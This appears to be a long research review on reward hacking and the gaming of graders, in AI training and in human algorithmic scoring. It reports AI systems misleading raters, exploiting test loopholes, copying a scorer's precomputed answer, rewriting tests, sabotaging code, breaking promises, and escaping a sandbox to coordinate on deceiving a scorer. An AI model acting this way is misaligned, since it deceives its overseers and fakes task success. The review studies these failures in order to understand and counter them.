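| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model deferred to the user, accepting almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa model had answered all of these questions correctly, yet it changed 40% of its answers when the user suggested the same answer it had given. Some of its errors must therefore come from a general sensitivity to the wording of the prompt rather than deference.

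None of this shows that annotators reward agreement when they shouldn't. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, then rate how much each answer agreed with the claim. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's classifications of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgement of three researchers 92% of the time.

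They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, 8.6 in votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Many of the larger differences concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The size of the difference seems to depend more on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do than on a general taste for flattery.

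Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these datasets. A small preference in the data can have a large effect after optimisation, and a policy rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims might also learn to agree with invalid ones.

### Written rubrics and language-model judges

Developers can replace human annotators with a language model that judges the answers, often using a written rubric that lists what to reward. According to Wang and colleagues, such a reward carries over the judge's blind spots and its biases about language. An answer may need to do little to satisfy such a judge. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment with simulated annotators, keeping the longest of eight answers to technical questions, with no training, won 57% of comparisons, one point less than training on a reward model.

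An answer can satisfy a rubric's explicit criteria without serving the rubric's purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement, though the request hadn't mentioned it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

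They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps under each of 40 rubrics. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. They tested the trained models on 3,328 prompts with a separate grader that knew whether the user's claim was valid. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rubric emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% when the judge had no value to promote. The gap between paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end, and was positive for all 20 values. It reached 6.0 points for supportiveness.

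The rise over the neutral judge was consistent but small, averaging two points, although the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had chosen these 20 values expecting them to favour agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. A well-meant rubric can therefore reward agreement by accident, but the experiment doesn't estimate how often developers write such a rubric.

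### Wrong answers that convince people

A policy trained on an imitation of human raters' judgments may learn to exploit the raters' own weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing human judgments of a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

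For the questions, they trained one policy on a reward model fitted to judgments of such arguments and another on a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. In the main study, 35 experienced readers rated the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience rated the programs, with ten minutes per program.

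| | Errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after the model's training, although the answers were barely more often correct. On the questions with the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Most individual raters made more errors after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

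The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. Their invented evidence was more plausible and their arguments had fewer contradictions. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones more often passed the raters' tests. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

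How far the finding applies to ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. This left the policy with little to learn except how to persuade.

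When the training was rerun with the general reward model, full passages, a newer Llama model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original. Restoring the full passages was probably the main reason, because accuracy stayed close to chance when they were cut again. But even with the cut passages, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the written reasoning must have made some difference too.

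Wen and colleagues reportedly replied that they limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. The original experiment therefore still shows that people become worse judges of a policy's output when the policy is trained on a reward that can't measure correctness, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

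### Predicting the grader before exploiting it

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) investigated whether training teaches a policy to predict what the grader will accept. They trained language models to solve programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the grader. The grader had three known loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers used a complete set of tests, held out of training, to measure whether programs solved the problem.

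The main experiments used a model with 14 billion parameters. Throughout training, the researchers showed it the same collection of programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how a wrong program might get past the grader. Two other language models rated its replies. The table gives the training step at which each ability passed a fixed threshold, and the step at which hacks made up at least a quarter of the model's own programs in two consecutive checks.

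| Ability or behaviour | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong program can pass | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

The score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. This decline began well before hacking became dominant. In between, the policy wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

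The answers to the questions predicted later hacking better than current behaviour alone did. Some versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but showed all three abilities on many of the test programs. Twenty steps later, their hacking rate averaged 37%. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but rarely showed the abilities reached only 25%. The model's written reasoning was less informative than its answers, omitting about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked directly.

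At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and changed the grader without telling them. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the one that remained. Training on the complete tests cut hacking from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before. When they restored the original grader, sustained hacking came back in only 22 steps. Random rewards, by contrast, reduced both hacking and the model's ability to explain it.

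The move to the remaining loophole doesn't by itself show that the policy was reward-seeking, because a policy that merely repeated whatever had earned reward would also move there. The ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did, which is stronger evidence. The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming problems without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. The abilities therefore seem to contribute to hacking, although removing the directions also made more programs fail even the incomplete tests.

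The model's answers may overstate what it would work out unprompted, because asking how a wrong program could pass suggests that one can. The order of the stages depends on the chosen thresholds. All the experiments used programming tasks with loopholes that the researchers already knew about. The researchers also never told the policy that the grader had changed, although doing so would have tested reward-seeking more directly.

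## Observations of AI systems in training and use

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers trained or tested for the purpose, but similar failures have occurred in products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

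OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation fits the laboratory evidence that people's choices slightly favour agreement. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update also changed the model's use of memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

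The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The user trial measured immediate approval, which is nearly what the new reward measured, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval no longer matched usefulness. The testers' unease was closer to an independent measure of usefulness.

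### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, whose votes some of the earlier studies used as preference data, is also a public leaderboard. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released. When the site's operators added the released version, it ranked about 32nd.

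Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site favoured a few large companies. These companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Selecting the best result can raise a rating by chance alone. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that imitates the site.

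The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that they listed only the rating of the version a company released. They rejected the assumption that all the variants were equally good, comparing it to treating the best shooter in basketball as merely lucky. They also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge rather than human voters.

The operators have a good answer to the criticism about luck, since fresh votes after a release can correct for it. But more votes don't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes. That advantage is an improvement if the target is what voters like, and gaming if the target is how capable the model is.

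### How often models exploit graders

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, and that disabled a step the timing depended on.

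METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder. The counts could be too low, because each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

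*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (MIRI, 2026) quotes METR's finding on MirrorCode, another set of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string. It counted attempts to break the rules, such as looking up the answer online or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's figures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to breaking the rules when asked.

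In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The primary source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures.

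| Evaluator and tasks | Model | Runs with cheating or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST (2025) | o3 | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench (2025) | o3 | about 30% |
| METR, early MirrorCode tasks (early 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% |
| UK institute, cybersecurity (July 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| UK institute, cybersecurity (July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| UK institute, cybersecurity (July 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
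| Gray Swan (December 2026) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan (December 2026) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan (December 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan (December 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Different evaluators' figures for cheating aren't comparable, because some tasks make cheating easier than others and each evaluator defines it differently. Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file another team was still using. That is harmful, but it is a different kind of act from stealing a grader's answer.

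Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the decline is probably real, but the exact order of the best models is uncertain. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are Google's lighter ones, so size may explain some of the difference. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

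OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the difference to changes throughout training, including in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. It also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what these tests can reveal.

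Much less is known about ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, of which a language model classified 6.0% as reward hacking and 9.1% as sycophancy. These percentages are shares of the reports rather than of all use, and they exclude hacks that users didn't notice.

### An ambiguous rule in chess

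Researchers can count how often a model cheats only if there is a clear rule for it to break. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeats an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt describes a test of "your ability to play chess" in which only a win earns a point. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, was available on the same computer. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed that use in its final output.

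Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The next version of the prompt therefore used the phrase "your own ability" and linked to a file defining it as what one can work out from one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention chess engines or forbid tools. Astra read it at the start of all five runs, never used Stockfish, and lost every game.

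Five runs is a small sample, since a model that used the engine 40% of the time would still avoid it in all five about 8% of the time. But other wordings had similar effects. Hoang tried 41 prompts three times each, then ran the five most promising ten more times each, counting only the new runs so that lucky early results would not matter. When "your ability" was changed to "your own reasoning", with no file, the model used the engine in one run out of ten.

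An evaluator who counts all engine use as cheating would report a rate of 100% for the original prompt and about 10% for a prompt that differs by a few words. Brendan Long, a reader, objected that the lower rate does little to help users, who need a system to do what they intend without first searching for the wording that works. That is a good reason to count the 20 runs as failures, but it doesn't show that Astra knowingly broke a rule. Astra also gave up any chance of a point when it followed the definition, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing the stated score above all else, though it may have expected the real grader to disapprove of using the engine.

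METR's tests provide better evidence of knowing violations. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to take the scoring program's answer followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat barely reduced its reward hacking.

Better benchmarks can solve part of the problem of counting reward hacks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds known hacks into coding tasks so that software can detect their use. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model is also very good at identifying reward hacking in unambiguous cases. The chess case was difficult because it was ambiguous.

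### Measuring reward-seeking

Even an accurate count of cheating can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model is also honest when it expects the grader to reward honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by making models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what their users or developers wanted. The study was a collaboration between Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI.

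Models can recognise a test when the prompt states the grader's preference. When the researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a trap and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preference as a fact. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on that preference, so a model could not just imitate the behaviour.

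Teaching a model a single new belief would still leave its motive unclear. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented EU law required list comprehensions, and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

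To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of facts. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, and another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$, such as ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

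where $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. For averages across features, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that is already very common or very rare has little room to change.

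Researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average, the grader gap rose during training against all three. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority in its documents. The rise was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some longer ones.

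Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

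| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the new belief made it less honest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

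The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by rewriting the test files. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap in the use of list comprehensions was 33 points before this training and 86 after it. For the other, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less strongly. The method was also tested on models trained to please a particular authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

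The rise during training comes from a single run. The checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Training on the documents may have had side effects, and the researchers did not compare the models' behaviour on a wide range of unrelated prompts. The difference between early and late checkpoints is more reliable than the size of any one gap, because flaws in the documents would affect every checkpoint.

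### Less cheating and more reward-seeking

The honesty results show how visible cheating could fall while reward-seeking rises. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time and the early checkpoint 24%. Tested only in this condition, the late checkpoint would appear more honest, although its honesty depended far more on the grader. Developers could produce the same pattern by getting better at catching and penalising cheating.

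It is not known whether this explains the low rates that Gray Swan found. Højmark and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may cheat less because training has improved their goals. Finding out would require repeating the two-copy experiment on them. Some signs suggest that the issue extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. Awareness of a grader is necessary for a model to obey it, but not sufficient.

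### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Results from Redwood's models suggest that learning to cheat in one way can have broader effects. Learning to rewrite test files made the models more sensitive to a grader's unrelated preferences in coding style. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported a more serious kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be exploitable.

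As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its training. It cooperated with malicious requests, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

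The researchers told the model about the exploits and chose tasks where they would work, so the experiment does not show how often normal training leads to the same result. When the training prompts described the cheats as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. This suggests that the broader misbehaviour came from learning to do something forbidden rather than from the exploits themselves. Faisal reports that another Anthropic study, in August 2026, again found that cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

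Cheating can also spread between models without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 AI agents, based on six leading models, could see their teammates' work. In the first round, when the agents had no earlier work to copy and knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, as 34% still cheated.

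Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. With no teammates' work to copy, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Agents also shared ways to cheat in a real incident in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The incident doesn't establish that the messages led agents to cheat when they otherwise wouldn't have, but Vaid's experiments make that plausible. If they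 did, testing agents one at a time will underestimate how often they cheat in groups.

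## Field studies of people scored by algorithms

People also look for ways to raise their scores, but outside a laboratory researchers seldom know how people would have behaved if nobody had been scoring them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) addressed this problem by paying 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya to change how they used their phones. They chose at random what to pay each person for.

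The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit. Lenders' apps record how applicants use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. Around the time of the study, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Fraudsters target these scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scammer had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

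Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app estimated facts about participants, such as their income, and paid them more for a higher estimate. The researchers already had a measure of each fact, mostly from a survey participants took when they joined. Making extra phone calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income, so a participant who raised the estimate this way was gaming it. The study therefore has an unusually clean measure of gaming, but it can't show whether a score leads people to improve.

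### What it costs to change a behaviour

The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each Wednesday it offered participants a challenge for the week. Some challenges paid a flat sum, which let the researchers see how people used their phones without an incentive. Others paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers drew the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few rates were negative.

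They converted the responses into costs by assuming, as in the essay example, that people increase a behaviour by its weight divided by its cost. If a reward of one cent per text leads someone to send 29 more texts a week, the cost is 1/29, or about 0.035. The last column of the table shows this calculation for some of their estimates.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra per week for each cent of reward |
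|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Because the payments were random, the study is good evidence that they caused the changes in behaviour. The size of each response is less certain. For example, a direct comparison found 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most estimates of these side effects were too imprecise to use, so the final model left them out.

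People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from something the survey didn't capture.

### A regression that expects people to respond

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict the target from people's normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues add the expected response to that behaviour before choosing the weights. Leaving out the side effects, their estimator minimises

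$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\Big(x_{ik} + \frac{\gamma_i\,\beta_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for person $i$, $x_{ik}$ is how much of behaviour $k$ that person normally does, $\beta_k$ is the behaviour's weight and $c_k$ is its cost. The constant $\alpha$ is the same for everyone, and $\gamma_i$ is the person's gaming ability. The scorer can't observe $\gamma_i$ when it uses the rule, so the estimator averages over the range of abilities seen in the experiment.

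Gaming behaviour $k$ adds $\gamma_i\beta_k^2/c_k$ to person $i$'s score, where $\beta_k$ is the behaviour's weight, $c_k$ is how hard it is to change, and $\gamma_i$ varies from person to person. As with padded essays, this hurts prediction only because the gain differs between people, which adds noise. Halving a weight cuts this noise to a quarter but only halves what the behaviour contributes to the prediction. The noise is greatest for behaviours that are easy to change, so the estimator reduces their weights most and relies more on harder ones.

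The next table compares the resulting "strategy-robust" rule for income with one from LASSO, a standard form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. The researchers limited both rules to three behaviours so that participants could understand them. The weights are in cents per call or text.

| Behaviour | Cost | LASSO weight | Strategy-robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
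| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Both rules treat calls as a sign of high income and sent texts as a sign of low income. The robust rule reduces the weight on sent texts by 73% but the weight on calls by only 13%. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

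Excluding every behaviour that is easy to change is simpler, but it did worse in the researchers' simulations because some of those behaviours carry useful information. Refitting did not reliably solve the problem either. In simulations based on the Kenyan costs, a LASSO rule that the researchers kept refitting came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When the target was intelligence, it eventually did worse than if they had never refitted it.

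### What happened when people learned the rule

In the final phase, between November 2019 and January 2020, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the user as, for example, a high earner. The experiment randomised whether a LASSO rule or a robust one set the payment, and whether the participant could see the rule. Those who could see it read a plain-language formula, such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make", and could try different amounts on a calculator.

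People who couldn't see the rule were poor at guessing it. In the income challenge they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically clear. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Secrecy therefore gave protection, but participants in 2019 had no chatbot to help them guess the rule.

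The researchers measured error by comparing each payment with what the person should have received given their true characteristics. The table shows the root mean squared error in dollars across all targets. This measure gives large errors more weight.

| Condition | LASSO | Strategy-robust |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
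| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |

The researchers estimate that disclosing the LASSO rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden LASSO rule to a disclosed robust one would increase error by only 9.3%. The robust rule's own error was 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden. When both rules were disclosed, the robust one had 11% less error than the LASSO rule, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, its advantage was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

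The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated how much people would game the LASSO rule. The method may therefore work without precise cost estimates, as long as it avoids the most vulnerable rules. That would make it more practical, because few scorers can run an experiment like this one. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would respond to each payment. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on the guesses did substantially better than LASSO for income and about the same for intelligence.

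The estimated increase in error from transparency is less certain than the robust rule's advantage. A 2023 draft of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported increases of 17% and 6% instead of 23% and 9.3%. According to the study's online appendix (2026), the researchers favoured targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. This probably made gaming look more damaging than it would be for a typical target.

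The appendix also repeats the comparison without people who had earlier earned money for a behaviour in the rule. The disclosed robust rule still had 12% less error than the disclosed LASSO rule. But the LASSO rule's error was 5.12 when hidden and 4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer seemed to increase its error. The 5.12 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.45, so the result doesn't rule out a real increase.

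The percentages are also hard to apply to actual lenders. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the income rule was barely better than paying everyone the same amount. A lender with a more accurate score has more to lose from gaming. Borrowers also have to repay a loan, and they may have months to work out how to get one.

### Essays written to fool a grader

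Research on essay graders has mostly started with an essay designed to beat the grader. The best-known target is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999 and which helps to mark the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that scores essays on a small set of features. According to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, it measures vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation and development by the number and average length of an essay's sections. It therefore closely resembles the school board's essay scorer.

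ETS was the first to look for exploits, and challenged writing specialists to fool its essay-scoring software, e-rater. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were the only grader in a high-stakes test. According to a 2014 summary of the paper, ETS responded by building flags for such essays into later versions.

In 2014, Perelman, a critic of automated grading who ran university writing programmes, built BABEL with three undergraduates in four weeks. The program turns up to three keywords into an essay of meaningless prose. One of its essays begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." E-rater gave that essay a 6, the highest score.

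Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an online practice service for the GRE. Of the 38 essays he counts, 16 received a 6 and none received less than a 4. Length seems to have mattered, since 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. He made the longer essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two shorter ones. His *BABEL Generator* web page mentions another essay that received a 0 for being off topic and a warning that it was too long to score accurately, so the 38 leave out at least one failure.

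These essays prove that e-rater could give top marks to text with no meaning. They don't show how many students exploit this, because Perelman built them to succeed and no student wrote them. The trick would also have worked less well in the real exam. By Perelman's account, a trained person also marked every GRE essay, and if that mark differed too much from e-rater's, a second person's mark replaced the software's. Nonsense would almost certainly have triggered this check, but a subtler exploit might not have. If e-rater overrated a coached student's essay by half a point and the human rater did not, the two marks could still be close enough to average, and the student would gain a quarter of a point.

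### The BABEL detector

ETS researchers then developed a detector, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. The method trains a classifier on both computer-generated nonsense and essays that people wrote in good faith. ETS received a patent for the method in 2023.

A detector of this kind can flag nonsense without making the scorer better at detecting it. Perelman points out that in the ETS study, an updated e-rater still gave the BABEL essays moderate to high scores. Essays for two GRE-style tasks received 3s and 4s. On what he believes was a test for teachers, about 75% of 20,000 BABEL essays scored 5 out of 6. Nearly all the BABEL essays scored 5 on a task that was probably from an English test for foreign students.

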